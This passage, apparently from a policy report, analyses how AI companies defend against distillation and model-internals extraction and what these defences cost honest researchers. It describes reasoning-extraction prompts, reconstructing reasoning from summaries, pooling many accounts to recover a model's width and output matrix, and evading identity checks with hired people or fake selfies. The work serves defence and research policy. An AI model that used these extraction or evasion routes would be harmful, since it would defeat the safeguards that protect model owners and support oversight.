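Shared seeds could mislead honest evaluators about how precise their results are. Suppose a team uses ten accounts to ask a model the same question 100 times, ten times per account, and the model refuses 30 times. If the answers were independent, the standard error of the 30 per cent refusal rate would be about 4.6 percentage points. But if the seeds are fully shared, every account gets the same ten answers, and the standard error is about 14.5 points. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that large academic evaluations would see less variety, and recommend offering these evaluators approved access without shared seeds.

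The method also doesn't work for internals, because computing a model's activations and logits for a given text involves no random choice. A company therefore has no seed to share unless it adds noise.

### Withholding the reasoning

The large AI companies have concentrated on hiding the model's reasoning, which distillers want most, rather than on making answers harder to combine. Using more accounts doesn't help distillers get the reasoning if no account can obtain it.

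In February 2026 Anthropic was still developing safeguards of this general kind. On 12 October its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) adds that the safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, and that Anthropic measured the reduction in reasoning tokens, with distillers now extracting 10 to 100 times fewer.

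This is a large effect, and Anthropic measured it on real campaigns. But the count presumably covers only the distillers that Anthropic can recognise, and it measures how much they took rather than how much their models learned. If the reduction applied evenly to a campaign the size of Alibaba's, which had 151 million exchanges, the equivalent of 1.5 to 15 million would still get through. Even the lower figure is about ten times what Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February.

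O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI's own testers tried to extract protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation, and succeeded 54 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra. One new safeguard looks for reasoning in the instructions that the model sends to outside tools, because users could make the model copy it there. Another deletes the stored reasoning if a user edits an earlier message, which stops people from rewriting the conversation and asking the model to explain its previous thoughts. The test measures how well these safeguards work against attacks that OpenAI thought of, but does not directly measure what a determined network collects.

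Sources also disagree about how much hiding the reasoning helps when users still see a summary. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's tests, student models learned more from exact reasoning than from high-level summaries, even after some reinforcement learning, which is further training by trial and reward. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that attackers could reconstruct approximate reasoning from the summaries, and that after reinforcement learning, training on this reconstruction worked about as well as training on the full original reasoning. The two findings may be compatible, because the attackers in the second study rebuilt the missing steps before training on them. That paper appeared in September, so it doesn't show whether the safeguards announced in October and November prevent such reconstruction. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation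 Defense?* (2026) warns that defences look stronger than they are when their designers don't specify what the attacker can do.

O'Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong. The conflict is even greater for outside safety researchers, because withholding material prevents pooling by denying it to everyone, while a programme that exposes internals exists to give researchers that material.

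### Altering answers covertly

The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation attempts, so that the people behind them gain less. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the agencies want companies to do this, without telling the user, when they are highly confident that a request is malicious. The argument for secrecy is that a banned network soon moves to new accounts, while one that doesn't know it has been caught may keep collecting bad data.

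Researchers have developed ways to change a model's written reasoning so that other models learn less from it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) steers the model towards words that are plausible but teach a student model less, and a single setting controls the trade-off between the model's own accuracy and the harm to the student. The changes can be easy to notice, though. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that this method sometimes switched to another language partway through its reasoning about an English question. The final answer could still be correct even when the reasoning had become worse, so checking only final answers would miss the damage. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to make such changes harder to notice by concentrating them in the few sentences that matter most to the reasoning.

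The agencies themselves write that Chinese companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures. Honest academics usually run no such checks because they have no reason to suspect that the answers are false. Covertly altering answers may therefore deceive them more reliably than it deceives distillers.

Researchers whose work resembles a campaign are most at risk. Khilar's best monitor flagged every simulated team that ran a standard mathematics test from ten accounts, so the altered answers could end up in published evaluations. The error would be even harder to see in a model's internals, because a person can notice that a chain of reasoning makes no sense but can't tell that 4,096 numbers have been shifted slightly. A researcher who trained a probe for deception on such numbers might conclude that the model has no clear internal sign of lying, while another laboratory with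 unaltered activations might find one, and neither would know why they disagree.

A refusal or a suspension delays a researcher's work, but she knows about it and can appeal. A company that uses noise could keep researchers similarly informed by stating the σ of every answer, as statistical agencies often do, so that they can allow for it in their analysis. But a colluding group would also see σ rise and know when to switch to the next account. That risk seems acceptable for vetted researchers, since the company already knows who they are and can close their accounts openly.

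## Verifying identity and vetting researchers

Suspending a researcher achieves little if she can return under another name. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur proved that without a trusted authority to certify identities, one party can present multiple identities, except under conditions he considered unrealistic for a large system. He was writing about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers that know nothing about each other share storage or work, but his argument also covers the ways an AI company might try to tell researchers apart without such an authority.

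One way to check that applicants are different people is to make each of them solve a hard computational puzzle, on the theory that two people have more computing power than one. A party with a thousand times the computing power of the weakest honest applicant could then pass for a thousand applicants. If applicants solve their puzzles at different times, a party can pass for any number of applicants, because the same computers can solve one puzzle after another.

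Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't help much either. If three recommendations are enough, three colluders can admit any number of people who don't exist. Even someone working alone can get fake identities admitted if members test newcomers at different times. In a programme with 200 members that requires five recommendations, she could present a different identity to each of 40 groups of five, and all 40 would get in.

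A certifying authority can prevent this, but only if it gives each person exactly one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for ensuring this, and that in practice doing so requires a manual or in-person check. The authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

An AI company in this role therefore has to check that an applicant exists, that she hasn't enrolled before, and that she is still the person using the account. A passport shows only that she exists. To find out whether she has enrolled before, the company has to compare her with every earlier applicant. Matching passport numbers could miss an earlier enrollment, because she may have two passports.

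Douceur also warned that a system can rely on an authority without acknowledging it. For example, a network that identifies computers by their internet addresses depends on whoever assigns them. Similarly, a research programme that accepts any university email address relies on every university's IT department, including those that give addresses to visitors and former students.

### The price of another identity

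Checks that can't rule out false accounts can still make them expensive. Suppose an attack needs *N* answers, each account may receive *B*, and each account that passes the checks costs the attacker *c*. The attack then costs

⌈*N*/*B*⌉ × *c*,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts. The table compares an account that costs $5 with one that costs $300 because somebody has to pass an identity check. Both prices are invented. The first two rows use the earlier example of a model 4,096 numbers wide and a cap of 500 logit vectors per account.

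| What the attacker wants | Accounts | Cost at $5 each | Cost at $300 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's width and a disguised copy of its output matrix | 9 | $45 | $2,700 |
| The output matrix up to a rotation | 16,790 | $83,950 | $5,037,000 |
| As many chat accounts as Anthropic reported in February 2026 | 24,000 | $120,000 | $7,200,000 |

The higher price could make a large chat network unprofitable. The 24,000 accounts collected about 16 million exchanges, so the account cost per exchange would rise from less than a cent to 45 cents. But $2,700 wouldn't deter anyone who seriously wanted to know a model's width. Lowering the cap also raises the cost. With 250 vectors per account, the same attack would take 17 accounts and cost $5,100.

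In a small programme, the risk of exposure probably matters more than the price. Suppose each false application has a 5 per cent chance of exposing the whole group. The chance that nine applications all go unnoticed would be 63 per cent (0.95⁹). If the company also turned down two of every three applications for other reasons, the group would need about 27 applications to get nine accepted, and the chance that none exposed it would fall to 25 per cent.

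None of this applies to colluders who are already in the programme under their own names, because for them *c* is zero and there is no false application to expose.

### Identity and organisation checks in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI verify only some of their users. Anthropic first asked some consumers for government ID and a live selfie in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks for a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and rules out photocopies and IDs stored on a phone. Someone verifying an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Persona, an outside company, collects and holds the documents and selfies, and Anthropic can consult them there, for instance to review an appeal.

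Anthropic also uses these checks when it suspects abuse. If its systems detect signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country such as China, Anthropic can require that person to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. This requires fewer checks than verifying everyone, but it affects only accounts that have already raised suspicion. Someone who makes six ordinary-looking requests a day might never have to verify their identity.

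OpenAI asks for similar documents and adds a rule aimed at Sybil accounts. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, each individual may verify only one account or organisation, and attempts to verify more can lead to a block. The rule was looser when OpenAI introduced it in April 2025. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, so one person could have verified at least four a year. That version slowed people down but didn't limit the total number of organisations they could verify.

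For businesses, OpenAI may check registration or tax records and ask for proof that the applicant is entitled to act for the organisation. These checks can confirm that a company exists, but one person can own several companies. MiniMax's shell company could have been properly registered and still been a front. To detect a front, a provider has to find out who owns and controls the company.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI accepts student cards or staff badges as proof of identity, so their identity checks show who a researcher is but not where she works.

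### Programmes for security professionals

The companies vet applicants much more thoroughly before they relax a model's safeguards for cybersecurity work. These programmes offer models that refuse fewer requests, without access to activations or gradients, so they are a precedent for how to admit researchers but not for how to protect a model's internals.

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April 2026, when Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations its Mythos Preview model, OpenAI took a broader approach, letting users unlock more powerful capabilities by passing stricter verification. By the autumn Anthropic had adopted tiers too. Its *Cyber Verification Program* has three, and OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has two.

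| Tier | Who may apply | Main requirements | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business verification, a description of the work, multi-factor login | One for an individual, no default limit for an organisation |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Evidence of professional security testing, company-controlled devices, background checks on staff | Up to 75 |
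| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authority to test critical systems, review together with the US government | Up to 25 |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals, an identity check and a hardware security key; for organisations, a separate review | Not specified |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval for advanced security testing | Not specified |

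Anthropic wants evidence that it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, at least two testers with professional certificates, and a recent client reference or test report. Someone using a shell company would therefore have to plan a year ahead and find two qualified people. Background checks are easier to fake because Anthropic only asks the organisation to attest that it carries them out.

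Several of the terms limit groups as well as individuals. Each organisation submits one application, and in the two higher tiers it can add only members of the team named in that application. If it exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. This caps the number of users but not what they obtain, so 75 approved users could still pool everything they receive. Anthropic also treats a company's Claude app and developer platform accounts as separate organisations, and each needs its own application.

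Both companies forbid approved users from passing access on. OpenAI bans resale and proxying, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let a firm's customers send their own prompts to the model. Anthropic also requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, except for organisations that already have an exemption for certain models.

For individuals, Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a government ID check followed by the kind of "know your customer" screening that banks do. OpenAI also requires a physical security key. The key contains a secret that can't be copied to another device, so a thief who tricks the owner into revealing her password still can't log in. A user who turns off the required account security can lose her approval, and would then have to verify her identity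 again and reapply.

Verification systems can also fail. OpenAI acknowledged a technical error in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts, and asked their owners to verify again.

### When the university vouches

A company can also ask for institutional sponsorship, in which someone at the researcher's institution who knows her confirms that she is real and is who she claims to be. OpenAI uses it for GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for the life sciences. At American universities without a company-wide agreement, the head of a laboratory or a designated lead applies on the laboratory's behalf, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. In larger organisations, an authorised member applies, and a verified owner or administrator of the organisation's account separately gives the final approval. One laboratory's approval does not cover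 everyone else with an email address at the same university.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* sets looser requirements for free accounts. Applicants must be faculty members or postdoctoral researchers who have published in an eligible field in the past three years. Each may invite up to two collaborators, who need academic email addresses and may come from other institutions. The University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* adds that students can join by invitation but can't apply.

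Invitations are convenient, but they rely on the kind of vouching that Douceur analysed. If the company doesn't verify each invited person, an approved professor could obtain two extra accounts by inventing two collaborators. The limit of two keeps the damage small, and counting all three accounts against one total would remove the incentive to invent collaborators.

Sponsorship can also tie an allowance to a job. Under OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, research credits belong to the account and institution named in the application, and a researcher who moves to another university has to apply again to receive new credits. That is reasonable for credits, which only pay for computing. In a programme with leakage budgets, the same rule would give her a new allowance every time she changed jobs, even though she still had the answers she got under the old one.

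### Bought, borrowed and stolen identities

Forgery is less necessary if real people will pass the checks for someone else. Each person shows their own passport, takes their own selfie, and then hands over the account. Every document is authentic, and a search for duplicates finds nothing.

One fraud case that Anthropic disclosed in September shows how easily an operator can hire people for this kind of work. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played most of the people users met. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted over 4,700 artificial personas, about three for every real person. To make the apps look authentic, the studio paid gig workers for video calls and social media follows, which Claude couldn't do. The workers were persuading lonely users, but an operator could hire people in much the same way to take selfies for identity checks.

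Fake selfies may also be getting easier to produce. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) urged standards bodies to reconsider how much they trust remote selfie checks used on their own, because AI can generate convincing video of a person.

A borrowed account is even harder to detect. A doctoral student who has reached her query limit may ask a colleague to run a few hundred queries for her. The colleague logs in from her own desk with her own security key, so she passes every technical identity check. The rules against proxying cover this case, but a company could enforce them only if it learned what the student received.

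Security measures work much better against theft. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer allow long-lived keys. The extortionists who used one victim's key for about three weeks would have lost access within a week under the seven-day rule. Organisations with Red Team or Specialized Access must already turn API keys off. However, a thief who takes over a researcher's computer while she is logged in can still send queries.

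These checks are therefore most effective against mass-produced accounts. A relay with 5,380 accounts would need thousands of real people, some of whom would probably reveal the scheme or try to keep the account. The checks are less effective against small groups, since someone who needs nine accounts has to find only eight willing friends.

### Limits that work without names

A per-person limit normally requires the company to know who is asking. Researchers may have good reasons to keep their queries private, since prompts can reveal a laboratory's unpublished ideas and some researchers look for faults in the company's own model. Cryptographers have found ways for a server to enforce a per-person limit without learning who the user is.

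*How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) describes a credential that its holder can use up to *n* times in each period. An issuer who knows the researcher gives her a "dispenser", essentially a secret number signed by the issuer. For each query, she computes a serial number from the secret, the current period and a counter that runs from 0 to *n* − 1. She sends the server the serial number with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she derived the number from a signed secret and that her counter is within the range, but reveals nothing else. The serial numbers look random, so even if the issuer and the server cooperate, they can't tell which queries came from the same person.

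If she tries to make one query too many, she has to reuse a serial number, and the server can then work out who she is. Each query also contains a value that combines her identity with a hidden number and a challenge that changes each time. In ordinary arithmetic, which simplifies the real scheme, the value would be

identity + hidden number × challenge.

Suppose her identity is 7 and the hidden number for this serial number is 4. A challenge of 2 gives 7 + 2 × 4 = 15, and a challenge of 5 gives 7 + 5 × 4 = 27. Either value alone is compatible with any identity. With both, the server can calculate the hidden number, (27 − 15)/(5 − 2) = 4, and then her identity, 15 − 2 × 4 = 7.

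Camenisch and colleagues designed their scheme to prevent problems such as a million people playing an online game on one licence. All copies of a dispenser share the same *n* uses, and exceeding that limit reveals the owner's identity. The scheme can tolerate a fixed number of accidental repeats, and an optional extension lets the issuer trace all of a cheat's past and future queries. It is also fairly fast. An earlier scheme needed more than 1,400 exponentiations, the main mathematical operation involved, to keep a cheat's chance of success below one in a million, while theirs needs 35 of a somewhat more complex version.

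The guarantee applies to each dispenser, not to each person, and the definition allows a user to obtain several dispensers, so the issuer must still make sure that nobody enrols twice. The allowance also refreshes every period, so it has the same weakness as any renewing budget. A company could avoid this by making one period last as long as it serves a version of the model.

With rate-limited anonymous tokens, the issuer enforces the query limit by restricting how many tokens each researcher receives. Privacy Pass, a set of internet standards published in 2024, supports tokens based on blind signatures. The user creates random tokens and disguises them, the issuer signs them without seeing what they are, and the user removes the disguise. The server can verify the signature and refuse any token that has already been used, but it can't link a token to the person who collected it. An issuer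 that signs 500 tokens per researcher limits each of them to 500 queries. A researcher could give her unused tokens to a colleague, but this wouldn't increase the total number of queries.

Personhood credentials address whether two accounts belong to the same person, a question that both of these designs leave to the issuer. In the proposal by Adler and colleagues, an issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential, perhaps after checking a tax number or seeing the person face to face. The holder can then prove to a website that she is a real person without revealing anything else. Each website sees a pseudonym that stays the same on every visit but differs from the ones other websites see. The site can therefore limit each person to one account and keep out someone it has banned, without knowing her name.

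Adler and colleagues want several issuers to exist, so that no single institution controls who can take part online. But if a company accepted credentials from four issuers, one person might be able to open four accounts. That is still far better than thousands, and the company could compensate by setting each account's budget at a quarter of what one person may have.

None of these tools prevents collusion. If nine researchers each have a personhood credential and 500 tokens, they can pool 4,500 answers, and every proof they submit will be valid because each researcher is approved and within her limit. Cryptography can't establish that she will keep the answers to herself.

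Anonymity can also prevent other defences from working. Khilar's monitor and the B4B defence both rely on linking queries from the same account, so neither could work with the unlinkable tokens of Camenisch and colleagues, although both could work with a lasting pseudonym. Anonymity would not affect a shared total for the whole model or a detector that examines all traffic together, because neither depends on who sent which query.

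### Deciding who should have access

Identity checks have to be followed by vetting, which is a judgement about the person, the project and the institution, because a verified identity doesn't establish whether someone should have access. An applicant may have a valid passport and a professorship and still plan to pass everything to a company that employs her as a consultant.

Anthropic came to a similar view from its cases of biological research. It found that automated filters can't reliably tell what a user intends in highly technical fields, where the same experiment may lead to a medicine or a poison. It concluded that safe access at the frontier requires programmes for trusted users, based on evidence about accounts and institutions. Queries about model internals are at least as ambiguous, since a request for activations looks the same whether the purpose is to study a model or to copy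 it.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for more than proof of identity. Applicants must prove their affiliation and their authority to apply for their institution, and the research must fit the institution's mission. The terms also cover the institution's own controls, including channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. The institution must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. If someone uses its access in breach of the terms, it must cover OpenAI's resulting liabilities to third parties, unless it is a government body that can't legally agree to this. This liability gives a university a reason to supervise its researchers that it wouldn't have if OpenAI contracted only with each researcher.

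Vetting can also consider pressures on an institution, over which an honest researcher may have no say. In an earlier, October version of the rules for its cyber programme, Anthropic listed the risk that someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and took a more cautious approach to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

### Vetting in other fields

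Other fields have vetted researchers for years. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) controls access to genetic and health data from research participants, mostly through the dbGaP database. Secure research centres hold confidential records, such as tax or census data, and let researchers analyse them only on the centres' own systems. The table's example of a secure centre is the United Kingdom's national system.

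| | Digital Services Act, Article 40 | NIH genomic data | UK secure research centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The regulator in the EU country where the platform is established, sometimes after a first assessment by the regulator in the researcher's country | A data access committee of NIH staff | The UK Statistics Authority, which accredits researchers and projects |
| What they check | Affiliation with a research organisation, independence from commercial interests, funding, data security, and whether the project needs the data | Whether the project fits what participants consented to, the applicant's seniority, data security, and the signature of an official at her institution | Qualifications or experience, a training course and test, and the project's ethics and public benefit |
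| What follows a breach | The regulator can end access, and data protection law can bring penalties for the institution | The NIH can suspend or end access, and the institution answers for the agreement it signed | Suspension or a ban, which can extend to the institution; unlawful disclosure of personal information is a crime |

Under Article 40 the platform doesn't choose its researchers. It has 15 days to ask the regulator to change a request, and can do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. AI companies, by contrast, control access to their own programmes. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access to its cyber programme at its sole discretion, and OpenAI reserves similar powers over its biology programme.

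The NIH has the clearest rule about sharing. An approved researcher may not pass the data to anyone outside her approved team, and collaborators at another institution must get their own request approved. This works because every approved researcher receives the complete dataset, so two who exchange copies learn nothing new.

In a programme with per-researcher limits, two approved laboratories may together have enough answers to find a model's width even when neither has enough alone. A rule that let approved people share answers would therefore permit the exchange that the limit was meant to prevent. Copying the NIH's approach would keep answers from outsiders but would not stop approved researchers from combining them.

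Article 40 has a similar gap because it sets no limit on the total data that several approved teams may obtain between them. Researchers apply for particular data for a stated purpose, and the regulator can require them to work in a secure environment. They must also be independent of commercial interests, which should keep out many applicants who want the data for a competitor. Researchers have to publish their results free of charge, which spreads the findings but not necessarily the underlying data.

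Secure centres come closest to dealing with pooling itself. The data stay on the centre's systems, and trained staff examine each table or chart before a researcher may take it away. They also look for differencing between new tables and earlier ones. Two researchers on separate projects can therefore combine only the results that have passed this check and whatever they remember or write down.

For model internals, such a check would work best against large secrets. A researcher's 500 logit vectors from a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens contain 50 million numbers, probably far more than any chart or table would need. The model's output matrix contains about 410 million. A linear probe for the same model has only 4,096 weights and could reasonably leave the centre. A reviewer would find it hard to tell a row of the output matrix disguised as a probe from a real probe, but taking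 out the whole matrix this way would require 100,000 exports.

Researchers could still memorise small secrets and take them out of the centre. The model's width, for example, is a single number, which a researcher could work out inside and remember after leaving. Even with a secure room, the company would therefore need to limit the total number of answers that people inside it may combine. It would have to apply that limit to everyone who shares a workspace, and keep the workspaces of different projects apart.

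## What the safeguards cost legitimate researchers

Some of the most useful research on model internals needs far more data than a thief does. A thief can recover a linear map 4,096 numbers wide from about 4,096 input-output pairs. Training a sparse autoencoder, one of the main tools of interpretability research, can take a billion lists of activations, about 244,000 times as many. At 500 lists a day, a researcher would need nearly 5,500 years to collect them.

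### Why an autoencoder needs so much data

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of activations is hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe each list as a sum of a few "features". Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as French text or an expression of doubt. The network turns the activations *h* into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild *h* from that list. In a common version, training minimises

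‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ × Σ*fᵢ*,

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt list. The first term is large when the reconstruction is poor, the second is large when many features are active at once, and λ sets the balance between them.

Researchers need so much data because some features are rare. If a feature occurs in one token per million, a billion tokens contain about 1,000 examples of it. But 500 queries of 1,000 tokens each would return only half a million tokens, which more likely than not would contain no examples.

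If the cap counts queries instead of lists, and each query returns 1,000 lists, the researcher needs a million queries to collect a billion lists, which takes five and a half years at 500 queries a day. But five queries could reveal a linear map if its inputs and outputs are both visible, so no single cap can allow the research and also prevent the theft. Releasing only the activations between whole layers would lower the risk, but a billion lists from each side of a layer would probably still be enough to train a good copy of that layer.

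The obvious solution is to run the computation on the company's servers. The researcher supplies the texts and settings, and the company's machines compute the activations, use them for training and discard them. Nobody has to transfer the 8.2 terabytes that a billion lists would fill at 16-bit precision. But the finished autoencoder is also large. With 65,536 features, it has about 537 million weights, more than the 410 million in the output matrix of the model in the earlier example. A cautious company might therefore withhold the autoencoder too, and show the researcher only which texts activate each feature most strongly.

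That would be enough for many studies, but not for someone who wants to invent a better training method. She would have to send her own code, and somebody at the company would have to review it, because a program that can read the activations could also hide them in its output.

Researchers can avoid these restrictions by studying models whose weights anyone can download. But Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) note in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that deployed systems with millions of users pose the most immediate risks, and that rigorous work often needs deeper access than the owners of those systems give.

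### Samples that are too small

Rate limits also hinder ordinary testing through queries and replies, because they can prevent evaluators from getting statistically significant results, as Charnock and colleagues note. If a model does something dangerous in 1 per cent of its replies and a new version does it in 2 per cent, an evaluator with 100 queries a day and five days for each version gets 500 replies from each. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.8 percentage points, so a one-point difference would usually not be statistically significant. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the 5 per cent significance level, the evaluator would need about 2,300 replies per version, or 46 days of queries in total, whereas two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week.

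Five teams could finish the work in a little over nine days by dividing the queries and sharing the replies. A rule against pooling forbids this, even though it is good scientific practice.

Log-probabilities would make such estimates more precise, as Charnock and colleagues point out, but the 2024 attacks used them to find the width of commercial models.

### Suspended, ignored or ineligible

Longpre and colleagues, most of them academics who test AI systems, collected their own and their colleagues' experiences. They knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generator company Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research, and found that Midjourney did this most often. They withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, but they describe one case, in which an artist's tests showed that Midjourney's model reproduced copyrighted images. The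 company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions and had difficulty opening new accounts because Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

These reports show that suspensions happened, but not how often. Longpre and colleagues call their sample imperfect because it leaves out people who were too afraid of the consequences to begin such research. The paper cites an example from social media that suggests this group may be large. In a 2023 news report, more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X for fear that its owner, Elon Musk, might sue.

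Applying for official access didn't necessarily help. Researchers without connections at a company sometimes heard nothing after they applied, which left them less able to make other plans than a refusal would have. Longpre and colleagues report a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees improved an applicant's chances, though they thought backlogs might explain part of the silence.

Eligibility rules exclude other researchers before anyone considers their projects. Anthropic offers no commercial access in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the rule shuts out an honest academic in Beijing along with the companies it is meant to stop. If she uses a relay, as some Chinese researchers do, her questions help hide the distillers' traffic. OpenAI's free academic accounts require a faculty or postdoctoral post, and the higher tiers of the cybersecurity programmes accept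 only organisations. Khilar, whose study is among the most thorough public tests of the monitoring companies might use, is an independent researcher and could not apply for either.

### Why academic accounts look suspicious

Anthropic found that academic accounts were among the routes fraudsters exploited most, so companies have reason to look closely at them. Programmes that offer students or security researchers cheaper access or less scrutiny help honest academics, but they also give fraudsters more reason to pose as them.

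Academic work also resembles model copying. The harmless teams that set off Khilar's monitor in the 17 later weeks had also set it off during the development weeks, when its first version raised false alarms in 79 to 80 per cent of weeks. That version caught a simulated distillation campaign about as often.

Even a researcher with a single account can have a query blocked because of its wording. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for developers, lists common prompts that the company's safeguards may block as attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. They include a request to fill in a "scratchpad" section before answering, and a data format with a field for reasoning. Researchers have used such prompts for years to improve a model's answers and to study how it reaches them.

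Someone who tests whether a model leaks its hidden reasoning has to imitate an attacker. In the campaign that OpenAI disclosed in September, the operators manipulated conversations until the model reproduced its reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. A tester of that safeguard would use the same method.

### When most of the people flagged are innocent

Even a fairly accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people if colluders are rare. Suppose a detector finds all nine researchers who are colluding but wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent researchers. If there are more than 900 innocent researchers, it will on average flag more of them than colluders.

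| Researchers in the programme | Colluders flagged | Innocent researchers flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9 | 1.9 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 9.9 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 9 | 99.9 | 92% |

In general, if a share *s* of researchers collude, the detector finds a share *d* of them, and it flags a share *f* of the innocent, the innocent share of everyone flagged is

(1 − *s*)*f* / (*sd* + (1 − *s*)*f*).

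If a detector catches every colluder but also flags 1 per cent of innocent researchers (*f* = 1 per cent), most of the researchers it flags are innocent whenever fewer than about 1 per cent of researchers collude. If it catches only half of the colluders, that threshold rises to about 2 per cent, and if nobody colludes, everyone it flags is innocent.

If the company with 200 researchers ran the detector every week and each result were independent, about 75 of the 191 innocent researchers would be flagged at least once in 50 weeks. In practice, the false alarms would be concentrated in laboratories that share scripts and run large benchmarks, which are often the most productive ones.

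The rate in this example is per account, while Khilar's is per weekly sample of traffic, where one false alarm can implicate a whole group. Khilar's false alarms also accumulated, and in simulations without any campaign, a quarter of runs raised at least one within 16 weeks. A stricter kind of test keeps the chance of any false alarm at 1 per cent however long it runs, so fewer honest users are accused, but it gives attackers more time. With the first version of the monitor, that test typically caught the plain campaign in the third week instead of the first. By then the answers collected were worth 12.7 points to the student model instead of 8.8.

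Khilar recommends that people review alarms before a company acts on them. But Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, allows the company to slow down, suspend or end a user's access when it merely suspects a violation.

### What 0.1 per cent counts

Anthropic has reported a much lower false alarm rate, below 0.1 per cent, for the classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, according to a Chinese news report on the company's October announcement (许, 2026, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*). That classifier doesn't look for accounts that work together, so the figure doesn't show how often Anthropic wrongly links or suspends honest researchers.

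It is unclear whether the rate counts requests, conversations or accounts. It most likely counts harmless requests, since the classifier blocks individual requests and Anthropic uses the same threshold to decide which blocked requests to charge for. If so, a typical user who sent 10,000 harmless requests would have fewer than ten blocked.

But researchers who study reasoning are unusual users. Suppose one harmless request in 2,000 comes from such research, and the classifier blocks all of these and no other harmless requests. The overall false alarm rate would be 0.05 per cent, well below the limit, but the research would be impossible. A company could show whether this is happening by publishing a separate rate for academic accounts.

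When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it told developers that it was sending requests on all topics related to biology and cybersecurity to the older Opus 4.8, and promised to reduce false alarms later. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That figure counts sessions and includes justified blocks, so it can't serve as a baseline for claiming that false alarms have fallen fiftyfold. The article also cites a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, who reported that Claude's coding tool had switched models without notifying him.

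### Paying for a refusal

In June 2026, Anthropic didn't charge for requests it refused before giving any output, or count them against the user's rate limit. 许 reports that Anthropic resumed charging on 24 September for refusals by safeguards with false alarm rates below 0.1 per cent. According to the current guide, Anthropic charges for refusals that concern biological harm, extraction of reasoning, or help with developing competing AI models, but not for those in cybersecurity or in its category for general harms. Every refused request now counts against the rate limit.

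Anthropic says it charges for blocked requests to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. A large campaign now has to pay for thousands of failed attempts. Honest users are also charged when their requests are blocked, and the guide acknowledges that harmless machine learning work can trigger the category for competing models. The guide justifies the charges by "low volumes of false positives", but a small research field can have most of its requests blocked without adding much to that volume.

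Suppose an academic tests the reasoning safeguard with 2,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each. If it works perfectly, she pays for two million tokens and receives no text. According to 许, accounts that keep trying also face tighter usage limits, so she might not finish the test. A programme for access to internals could easily repeat this mistake by deducting refused queries from a researcher's lifetime budget, although a refusal reveals almost nothing about the weights.

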